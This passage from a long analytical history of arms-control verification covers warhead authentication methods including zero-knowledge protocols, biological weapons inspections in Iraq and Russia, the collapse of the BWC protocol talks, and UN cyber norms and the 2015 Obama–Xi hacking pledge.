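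Governments have also had less confrontational options. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, which Britain blamed on Russia, the British government asked the OPCW to help identify the poison and did not demand access to a Russian laboratory. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria with the Syrian government's consent. The United States weakened the procedure in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the Convention allows no refusal.

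The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some violations, but there is little direct evidence that it has. Syria kept and used chemical weapons after joining the Convention in 2013.

### Telling a real warhead from a fake

An agreement to dismantle warheads would need a more revealing test, because a state could hand over dummies and hide the real warheads. The National Academies noted in 2005 that no agreement had provided for directly verifying nuclear weapons themselves, and none has since.

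Physicists have developed two main kinds of test for identifying warheads. An attribute test checks whether an object has properties that all warheads of a broad kind share, such as a minimum amount of weapons-grade plutonium. A template test compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Attributes are easier to agree on but also easier to fake. One American system set its threshold at only half a kilogram of plutonium, probably well below the usual amount, because a threshold close to the real figure would have revealed it. A cheat could therefore build dummies with relatively little plutonium.

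Templates, which are stored recordings of the radiation from a real warhead, are harder to fool. In a test on real American weapons, a computer compared the gamma rays from each object with stored templates. A score of about 1 meant the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Fetter and Rusek, in *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, report scores between 0.6 and 1.0 for weapons of the same type as the template, and at least 6.4 for everything else. But the inspector has to trust that the warhead used to make the template was genuine, and someone has to store a recording that contains design secrets.

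The usual way to protect those secrets is an information barrier, a shielded enclosure that contains the detector and its computer. The computer analyses the measurement and turns on a green light for yes or a red light for no. American scientists demonstrated an attribute system of this kind to Russian colleagues at Los Alamos in August 2000.

The barrier creates a new problem of trust. The host worries that the box contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that the light will turn green whatever is inside. As a partial solution, the host can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. If the host has rigged five of ten boxes, the inspector will use a rigged one and dismantle a clean one about 28% of the time, so a single check is not enough. The inspector also cannot freely examine a box that has just measured a warhead,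 because it might still contain secret data. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems much more complicated and may reduce confidence in them.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The most serious attempt to use an information barrier began in 1996, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted the agency to permanently monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons, to show that they would not use the material in weapons again. Some of it was still in the secret shapes used in the weapons. The IAEA employs inspectors from many countries, so showing them the raw measurements could also have helped other states build a bomb.

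Mayhew writes in *Verification Is Possible* that the participants settled on three yes-or-no questions for plutonium: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum. Measuring gamma rays settles the first two questions, and counting neutrons settles the third. The prototype, called AVNG, was a large box with red and green lights, and it shut down if anyone opened it.

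At first the United States, Russia and the IAEA could not agree on who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, the host would test it by secret methods and might reject it without giving a reason, or keep it. The three parties decided to design, build and test the equipment together. In 2002 the United States and Russia declared the study complete without putting any material under the scheme. American and Russian laboratories continued the work anyway, and demonstrated the prototype in 2009 and 2010 to the satisfaction of Russian security officials.

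Mayhew blames the outcome mainly on fading political interest and thinks the remaining disputes could have been settled. The demonstrations partly support this, but the IAEA never authenticated the finished prototype. The study also committed neither country to submitting any particular amount of material, so they lost little by abandoning the study.

Russia planned a simpler way to protect its warhead designs at Mayak, a storage site that the United States helped pay for. It would reshape the plutonium before storing it, which would remove the secret shape but also much of the evidence that the metal had come from a warhead.

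### Comparing warheads without recording them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research proposed a method that never records the secret. Their paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof lets people show that they know a secret without revealing it, by answering random challenges that would eventually expose anyone who was bluffing.

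The inspector compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A machine fires neutrons through each warhead at an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the array would normally record an image of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. The proposed detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics.

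Suppose the target is 1,000 counts and a genuine warhead adds 300 in one detector. The host preloads 700, so the total is 1,000. If the host has altered the warhead so that it adds only 260, the total is 960. Random noise is about the square root of 1,000, or 32 counts, so a shortfall of 40 could easily be chance. With ten times as many counts, the shortfall is 400 and the noise is 100, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

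The preloaded counts have to vary randomly too. If the host loaded exactly 700 every time, only the warhead's 300 counts would vary, by about 17. An inspector who saw several results could use that smaller variation to work out the number 300.

A host could try to hide the alteration by preloading one array with 740. But the host must prepare the arrays in advance, and the inspector randomly chooses which array goes with which warhead. If the array loaded with 740 went with the genuine warhead, it would give 1,040. With enough counts to see the difference, a cheating host has a one-in-two chance of passing one round and a 1-in-32 chance of passing five. Glaser (2015) describes this as about 95% confidence after five rounds.

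### Objections and experiments

Sandia National Laboratories held an exercise on the method in September 2014. In 2015 Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, praised the inspector's last-minute choice but found several weaknesses. The method shows only that objects match, so without a trustworthy reference all of them could be empty containers. Taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile would help, since a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. But inspectors would have to keep track of that warhead between inspections and have it present at each one.

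The method also protects secrets only when the test succeeds. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detector would show 700, and the inspector could work out that a genuine warhead adds 300. A slight misalignment would reveal the edges of parts inside the warhead. Collecting more counts makes a fake easier to detect but also makes these accidental images clearer, so some of the trade-off between transparency and security remains.

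The 2014 results came from computer calculations. In an earlier paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston had acknowledged that they still had to demonstrate a practical system. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues did so on a small scale by comparing arrangements of ordinary metal cubes, Cosmos reported. Two years later a group at MIT tested a related method on stand-ins for warheads. Their method passes the signal through a foil whose composition only the host knows, scrambling the measurement before the detector records it. In 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described a version that uses a neural network trained on simulated warheads.

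None of these zero-knowledge projects has tested a real warhead. In the American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Goldston described the work as "Wait and Hurry Up", because no treaty yet required it. He also argued that the two sides should develop the equipment together so that each would recognise it when it arrived. The Trilateral Initiative had made a similar decision more than a decade earlier.

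## 1991–2026: attempts to add inspection to the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and by 1991 Britain and the United States knew that the Soviet Union had been secretly violating it for years. Over the next decade, governments tried to add inspections. They had the most freedom to inspect in Iraq, which had just lost the Gulf War.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

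In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspectors could go anywhere at any time, and kept an embargo on Iraqi oil to make the government cooperate. No arms control treaty has given inspectors comparable powers.

UNSCOM's first biological team arrived in Iraq in August 1991. Iraqi officials admitted to a small military research programme but denied having made any weapons. Inspectors soon visited al-Hakam, the main production plant, which the Iraqis presented as an animal feed factory. The inspectors could not prove otherwise for almost four years.

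Trade records finally exposed the plant. In the late 1980s foreign suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that al-Hakam had made anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents.

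The inspectors had forced Iraq to admit production before the defection that popular accounts credit with exposing the programme. Walking through the plant had been inconclusive, so the inspectors compared what Iraq had bought with what it could account for.

UNSCOM demolished al-Hakam in 1996. Iraq said it had destroyed the filled weapons in the summer of 1991, in secret and without proper records, so inspectors could not confirm how many there had been. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological weapons. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks soon after the Gulf War, and it found no evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996. Inspection backed by sanctions had therefore changed Iraq's behaviour, although the inspectors could not show this at the time.

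### Why Saddam obstructed inspectors with little left to hide

Iraq kept blocking inspectors after it had given up the weapons, and most governments took this as a sign that it was hiding some. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam mainly feared that the inspectors, who wanted to search palaces and security headquarters, would learn how he protected himself. The United States was then trying to organize his overthrow from inside Iraq.

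Events gave Saddam grounds for this fear. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The American and British air strikes of December 1998, which began just after the inspectors left, hit some of the units that guarded him. In the bargaining model's terms, inspection had made conflict more valuable to the inspecting side.

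Saddam gave a different reason after his capture, telling an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to discover how weak Iraq was. As a prisoner, he had reasons to present himself as Iran's enemy, but his explanation is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's, since in both he was protecting a secret other than a hidden arsenal.

New UN inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002. Senior American officials had belittled their abilities before they arrived, Trevor Findlay noted in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, an annual from VERTIC, a London group that studies how treaties are checked. The inspectors carried out about 700 inspections in less than four months and found no active biological programme. American intelligence had judged in October 2002 that Iraq had one, partly because a defector had described mobile laboratories that did not exist. Another defector had helped reveal the truth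 in 1995, but by October 2002 there had been no inspectors in Iraq for almost four years to check such stories. The United States invaded in March 2003.

### Visits to Russia

The Soviet Union had not lost a war, so Britain and the United States had to ask for access. After Vladimir Pasechnik defected from the Soviet programme in 1989, they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev for an explanation. He invited them to visit sites of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian agency where Pasechnik had worked. Negotiations over the terms were so slow that the Soviet authorities had time to clean the buildings and prepare cover stories, according to an account in VERTIC's yearbook by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visits.

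A joint team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the milling machines, which can grind dried agents into fine powder, were for grinding salt.

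The Soviet side asked for visits in return. In December 1991 its team toured three sites connected with the abandoned American weapons programme, along with a contractor that made vaccines for the military. The visitors saw ruined storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons. Moscow continued to claim that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve, but Ken Alibek, a member of the team, later wrote that the trip had convinced him it was not.

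In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia put the arrangement in writing. The Trilateral Agreement allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, on about 24 hours' notice, as long as commercial secrets were protected. Working groups were also supposed to exchange accounts of past weapons programmes, help convert factories and arrange long stays for scientists. The three governments carried out only the visits.

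American and British teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. Russia defined each site by legal ownership, so the teams had to give up a visit elsewhere to enter neighbouring buildings that belonged to another organization. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they still found signs of work done after 1975, when the Convention took effect. These included large production lines in hardened buildings, test chambers for airborne germs and space for equipment to fill weapons. Some rooms had far stricter containment than the current work required.

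Kelly thought this confirmed what Pasechnik had said, but no visit produced a "smoking gun". The visitors' reports remain classified, so outsiders must rely largely on a participant's judgement.

### The return visits to companies

Russian teams came back to the United States in February 1994. They chose two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, in Indiana and Connecticut, and a government laboratory for animal diseases. The Indiana site had been a wartime anthrax factory, and the Russians found equipment that plainly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the inspectors in.

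In March the Russians visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Government advisers helped the company prepare, and Kelly reported that it dealt comfortably with the Russian requests. He thought the American visits were unlikely to have compromised commercial interests, but the American drug industry reacted as though they had and remained hostile for years.

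The demand for equal treatment had changed the process from an inquiry into a Soviet violation to a series of visits in which each side accused the other. Kelly called this the first step in the loss of British and American confidence, though he conceded that the visits might have stopped without it. But Russia did more than the companies to end the process. It refused to let the visitors into its military laboratories, where much of the weapons programme had been, and in October 1994 it gave an account of its past work that the other two governments found badly incomplete. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to his American counterpart about the process and got no reply.

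Obolensk dismantled facilities and equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk turned to other work. Kelly could not say how much of this was due to the visits, because Russian institutes were short of money and some had converted simply to survive.

He concluded that future inspectors would need good intelligence before they arrived, so that they could judge the explanations they heard. They would also need a full account of the host's past programme, preferably in writing. He thought managed access had worked badly in Russia because it depends on a cooperative host, and inspectors who already suspect cheating assume the worst when they are refused entry to a room.

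### From an experts' study to a draft protocol

While the visits went on, the Convention's members considered inspections for all member countries. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance, monitoring of scientific publications, and sampling and continuous monitoring inside plants. They concluded that no single measure could show whether a country was complying, but that some combinations could make cheating harder. In 1994 the members set up a negotiating group, which met in Geneva from January 1995. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned the competing proposals into a draft of about 200 pages.

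Under Tóth's draft, each country would declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme, such as laboratories for the most dangerous microbes, large vaccine plants and facilities for defence against germ attack. A new international organization would visit randomly chosen declared sites to check the declarations. The visits would be short and announced in advance, and the host would have considerable control over what the visitors saw.

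Any member that suspected a violation could request an investigation, including at an undeclared site. The organization could investigate a suspect facility only if a majority of its executive council voted in favour. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, challenge inspections go ahead unless that treaty's own executive council blocks them.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft and that redrafting could not fix it. He said it would do little to catch cheating, since a violator could leave its weapons site off the list or claim the equipment was civilian. He also warned that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against germ attack, and that it might weaken export controls on equipment useful for making weapons.

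The first objection was serious. If a country declared 50 sites and received five random visits a year, each site would have a 10% chance of a visit. If visitors to a guilty site found conclusive evidence half the time, the chance of exposing it would be 5% a year. That is lower than the roughly 7% a year suggested by the time it took the West to expose the Soviet programme, and the two combined give only about 12%. The figures for the visits are invented, but even generous ones leave random visits well short of reliable detection, and the visits would never reach undeclared sites.

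Supporters replied that the draft could work even if visitors never found a weapon. A violator would have to choose between declaring its plant, which would open it to visitors, and hiding it. If someone later discovered a hidden plant, the failure to declare it would itself be a violation. Accusers would no longer have to prove what the plant was for, which was the requirement that had made the Convention so hard to enforce. This is the best argument for the protocol, although it still relied on intelligence to find the hidden plant. Supporters also pointed out that the United States had asked for some of the limits on visits and investigations that it now criticized.

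The objection about trade secrets was weaker. Britain and several other governments held practice visits to vaccine plants and laboratories in the 1990s, and they generally reported that managed access had protected confidential information. The Russian visit to Evans Medical had the same result, even though the visitors were foreign and actually suspicious. The trials were few and mostly run by governments that wanted a protocol, but the industry offered little evidence that a visit had exposed a trade secret. Kelly believed that the reaction of Pfizer and the industry's trade association had contributed to the American decision.

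The practice visits could not show whether inspectors would catch a violator, because none of the hosts was hiding a weapons programme. The only real tests were in Iraq and Russia, where inspectors who already had strong suspicions saw equipment that did not fit the official explanation. To establish what had happened, they needed trade records or defectors, which inspectors choosing sites at random would not have had.

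American secrecy about germ defence soon became an embarrassment. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times reported on classified projects that included a CIA copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant that the Pentagon had built from commercial equipment to see how easily others could do the same. The government described the work as defensive. Diplomats told Jenni Rissanen, an analyst who followed the negotiations, that the United States had not mentioned the work in its yearly declarations under the Convention. A protocol with compulsory declarations might have forced it to reveal the existence of such projects, and other countries would then have asked about their purpose.

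At a conference that November, the United States proposed national criminal laws, extradition agreements and voluntary ways to answer questions about suspicious activity. Rissanen, writing for VERTIC, thought these measures inadequate because they gave investigators no access to suspect facilities and left the accused country in control. On the last afternoon, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, the members agreed only to hold annual meetings.

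### Voluntary declarations

The declarations that the United States had left incomplete are part of a confidence-building measure that began in 1987. Members report each year on matters such as their high-security laboratories, germ-defence programmes and vaccine plants. In 1991 they expanded the forms to cover past weapons programmes. Filing is a political commitment with no penalty for not filing, and no one checks the answers.

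More countries now submit yearly declarations. The State Department (2025) reports that the number passed 100 for the first time in 2023 and 110 in 2024, or about three-fifths of the 186 members it counted that year. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, put the membership at 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

Counting the forms reveals little about whether countries filled them in honestly. North Korea filed once, in 1990, to report that it had nothing relevant to declare. China has filed every year since 1989 without mentioning the weapons programme that the United States believes it ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. Russia regularly writes that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research and has never listed a military site. Kelly thought the form for past programmes was too limited to help in any case, because it covers only research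 and development since 1946. A country could answer it truthfully without saying how many weapons it had made.

The declarations are still useful because analysts can compare them with satellite images, scientific papers and earlier answers. A false declaration also gives other governments something specific to ask about, much as Iraq's unexplained growth medium did.

### Accusations and denials

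Because the Convention has no inspectors, the most detailed public judgements on compliance come from the US government, which has a stake in some of the findings. In its report covering 2024, the State Department found that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the Convention. It expressed concern about Iran and China but did not accuse either of having an active weapons programme.

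The Department concluded that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. Its public evidence includes costly renovations at a military virus institute in Sergiyev Posad that once developed weapons, and Russian laws that make it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. A modern laboratory for defensive research would need much the same buildings as the renovated institute. The secrecy is more suspicious, since a country that had closed its programme would gain from proving it. The United States imposed sanctions on several Russian organizations in May 2024 but held no talks with Moscow about the violation that year.

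The Department said North Korea had a national weapons programme that could edit genes and spread agents with sprayers or poison pens. It said it still had difficulty telling permitted medical and defensive research from prohibited work in Iran, and did not know whether the leadership had ordered scientists to preserve the option of making weapons. Its main current concern in China was military research on marine toxins.

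Russia rejects the accusations. When the 2021 edition appeared, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed the entire document as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. China, Iran and North Korea also deny having biological weapons. In 2015 North Korea responded to suspicions about a pesticide institute in Pyongyang by inviting members of the US Congress to inspect it, but none went.

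American critics, including the Federation of American Scientists in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* (2020), have also complained about the lack of evidence. The list of suspects has changed since 2005, when, according to Arms Control Today, it included Cuba and Syria as well as the four countries named in the latest edition. Some of the evidence is secret, so readers cannot tell a well-supported finding from a weak one. The mistaken judgement on Iraq in 2002 is a reason for caution, but so is the Soviet case, because much of the world doubted the American accusation of 1984, which was correct.

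In 2022 Russia made its own accusation, claiming that Ukrainian laboratories with American funding were working on biological weapons, and it became the first country to use the Convention's procedure for complaints to the Security Council. The laboratories did public health work, and Russia produced no credible evidence of weapons. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. In *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*, a June 2026 report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, Feshchuk quotes a Russian general repeating the charge and citing newly released American intelligence documents. A standing inspectorate could have visited the laboratories in 2022, and its findings would have been harder for either side to dismiss.

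### The 2025 proposal and the working group

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention and would develop an AI system to verify compliance. The Iraqi case suggests that such a system might help by comparing purchases, declarations and publications for many countries at once. It would still need governments and companies to supply the data, and someone would have to visit a suspicious plant to find out what it was making.

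The speech did not quickly lead to a working system. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Senate in March that agreements which could not be verified and enforced offered only "the illusion of security". The Biological Weapons Convention cannot be verified. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published when Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, still described a leadership vacuum on AI and biological weapons.

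The members had meanwhile resumed their own discussions. In December 2022 they created a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group's session in August 2026 made progress on a proposed body to review science and technology, including on how often it would report. Some delegations still wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. After that session, the group had five negotiating days left.

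Its last session opened in Geneva on 7 December and was due to end on 11 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the delegates by video that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He also listed what the Convention still lacked, including a permanent scientific body and any means of verifying compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). In August, delegates had come closest to agreeing on the scientific body, which would help members follow new technology but would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027.

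## 1998–2026: cyber norms

A cyber weapon consists of software and a way into someone else's computers, so it is even harder to inspect than a germ laboratory, which inspectors could at least enter. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 1998 without agreeing on a limit that anyone could verify. They have agreed on voluntary norms and a few pledges, and have increasingly accused one another in public of breaking both.

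### Why cyber weapons expire

An attacker usually gets into a well-defended computer through a flaw in its software or through hidden access, such as a stolen password. A flaw the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, and the attacker's code stops working on every computer that installs the patch. Hidden access ends when the defender changes the password or wipes the machine.

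Stuxnet, a program widely believed to be American and Israeli, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It used four zero-days in Microsoft Windows. A Belarusian security company found it in June 2010, and by December Microsoft had patched all four flaws. Stuxnet had probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges by then, but its makers could not expect the same flaws to work again on a careful target.

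Many targets do not install security patches promptly. In April 2017 an anonymous group published EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed for breaking into Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. In May a program called WannaCry, which the United States later blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

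A flaw can also stay secret for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart of more than 200 zero-day tools, estimated that they lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and a quarter more than nine and a half years. AI systems that search for flaws are likely to shorten these lifespans. A tool's owner cannot know in advance how long it will last, but showing it to a rival would make it useless at once.

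### Why nobody can count them

SALT I limited launch tubes, which take years to build and are fixed in a submarine's hull. A cyber tool is a file that can be copied easily, and one copy can attack a thousand computers, so a limit on the number of copies would mean little. A state could delete a tool in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a memory stick. To rule that out, inspectors would have to search the computers of the state's armed forces and intelligence services, where they would see almost everything else those services wanted to hide.

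Cyber weapons are also hard to define. An intruder who has copied files from a power company can often use the same access to shut down its equipment, and a defender who finds the intruder may not be able to tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage. A ban on preparing attacks would therefore restrict spying, which no major power has been willing to give up. Companies also use many of the intruders' tools to test their own defences.

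Attackers route their traffic through other countries and sometimes imitate other groups' code, so victims often learn late who was responsible. The United States was unusually quick to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, taking less than four weeks, reportedly because the NSA had already broken into North Korean networks. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to blame Russia for the 2017 NotPetya attack. A government that publishes its evidence may also lose the access that produced it, as Britain lost the ability to read Soviet ciphers in the 1920s.

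### From a Russian resolution to a permanent forum

Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Russia wanted a treaty, but the United States and its allies suspected that a treaty would constrain them but not Russia, and would give governments an excuse to control what people said online.

Since 2004, the General Assembly has passed the subject to six small groups of government experts, who met in private and could report only if they all agreed. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, lists reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. In the 2013 report, American, Russian and Chinese experts all accepted that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The 2015 report added eleven voluntary norms.

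The next UN expert group broke down in June 2017, four days before NotPetya began to spread. Its members could not agree whether to mention the right of self-defence and the laws of war. Cuba objected that such language would legitimize cyberspace as a battlefield. The American delegate replied that countries that refused to discuss the law seemed to believe they were free to act without limits.

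In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes: an expert group that the United States wanted and a working group that Russia proposed, which was open to every member. Both reported in 2021 and reaffirmed the norms. A second open working group then met for eleven week-long sessions and agreed on 11 July 2025 to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA.

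### The eleven norms

The norms of 2015 fall into three types.

| Type | What states should do |
|---|---|
| **Restraint** | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. Not attack other countries' computer emergency teams or use their own for attacks. Not knowingly let their territory serve for wrongful cyber acts. Respect human rights online. |
| **Protection** | Protect their own critical infrastructure. Keep technology supply chains secure. Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. |
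| **Cooperation** | Work together on stability and security. Consider all relevant information before blaming anyone. Share information against crime and terrorism. Answer requests for help when critical infrastructure is under attack. |

Only two of the norms put particular targets off limits: critical infrastructure and computer emergency response teams. None bans cyber weapons or requires a state to show that it complies. The infrastructure norm forbids activity that breaches international law and damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service, but it does not clearly forbid a state from breaking into a power company's network and keeping that access for later use.

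### Treaty or voluntary norms

The Global Mechanism began with arguments about procedure. At its organizational session in March 2026, Russia disputed how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated. Russia, Iran and China also insisted that all members approve the leaders of the forum's two thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. López appointed the leaders herself after consultations. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists Australia and Egypt as leaders of the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the group on building countries' capacity.

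The first full plenary met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) transcribes its debate on norms, which showed how little the main dispute had moved. Cuba called voluntary norms "an intermediary step" and asked for a binding treaty with permanent monitoring. Its delegate said attacks rose every year because compliance depended on political will. Portugal and Israel opposed a treaty. Many small states, including the Pacific islands, wanted help to carry out the existing norms before anyone wrote more. China asked for new norms on AI, data security, infrastructure and supply chains, and Iran wanted the chair to compile a draft of the proposals so far.

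Ukraine's delegate gave Cuba the sharpest reply, pointing out that the UN Charter is legally binding and Russia had broken it anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that legal force alone would change behaviour, although it does not show that voluntary norms work better. Monitoring is the harder problem for a treaty. Cuba suggested starting from the indicators in a global cybersecurity index, but that index rates countries' laws and defences, so a country with a high score could still be attacking others.

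The next day, the debate turned to international law. The EU's delegate told the United Nations meeting that more than 100 states, alone or through a regional body, had published their views on how the law applies. The Pacific states warned against rushing into new obligations before they had lawyers who could assess the existing ones.

Russia again pressed for binding agreements and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that took part in the preparatory talks. Russia has already obtained one binding UN treaty, on cybercrime, because governments could agree on rules for criminals more easily than on rules for their own armed forces. The treaty covers hacking and fraud, and Moscow itself plans to ratify it only with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for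 a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

Any member can block a decision of the Global Mechanism. Members can also exclude companies and researchers without giving a reason, and they blocked 50 of the 92 that applied, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Many of those organizations run or defend the networks under discussion. The thematic groups, which cannot make decisions, were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. A conference will review how the Mechanism works at the end of each five-year cycle.

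### The Obama–Xi pledge

The clearest test of whether a promise can change behaviour in cyberspace was an agreement made outside the UN. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through hacking to benefit its companies. The United States said it already followed this rule, so any change had to come from China. Both sides remained free to spy for national security.

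It is a good test because security companies were watching Chinese hackers before and after. In June 2016 the American company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, which followed 72 groups it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese state interests. FireEye counted the networks in which these groups were active each month, from what it saw while protecting customers and investigating break-ins. It recorded 262 compromised networks from early 2013, 182 of them American and the rest in 25 other countries. The monthly count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

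The decline in intrusions had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and some intrusions continued afterwards. FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

FireEye could count only what it detected, so some of the fall may reflect better hiding:

observed intrusions = actual intrusions × share detected

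A 90% fall in the observed number would mean that FireEye's detection rate had dropped to a tenth of its earlier level if the hackers were as active as before, or to a fifth if they had halved their activity. Either would be a very large drop for a company that already knew these groups well, so the hackers' activity probably did decline. A smaller loss of visibility is quite likely, since China was moving some of this work from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. The counts also did not separate commercial theft, which the pledge banned, from spying on companies for military purposes, which it allowed.

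FireEye treated the pledge as one cause among several. Xi was reorganizing the army and punishing corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients. The security company Mandiant had exposed one army unit in detail in February 2013, and American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers in May 2014, shortly before the decline became visible. In the summer of 2015 the United States was preparing sanctions, and China sent a senior official to Washington to avert them. On this reading, the threat of American penalties led China to cut back, and the pledge formalized that change.

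The evidence after the pledge is mixed. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within days of the announcement. In 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, one of whom had allegedly stolen commercial files from the American satellite-navigation company Trimble in January 2016. Prosecutors did not allege in the charges that the Chinese government had ordered the theft, though outside researchers had linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security.

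By 2018 American officials were saying openly that China had gone back to stealing. That November, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but also that attacks had dropped dramatically after it. This is fairly good evidence of a lull, because Joyce worked for an administration that was in a trade war with China and had little reason to praise Obama's deal. A month later the United States charged two men with hacking on behalf of the ministry. Their group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computers, which gave it a route to many victims at once.

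In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies as long as it would lose something valuable by cheating, which suggests why the restraint did not last. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions and protect a summit. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over theft of technology, and Beijing had less to lose. But some theft had resumed before the tariffs, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The pledge probably helped hold Chinese theft down for a year or two, after pressure had already begun to reduce it.

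### Attacks on critical infrastructure

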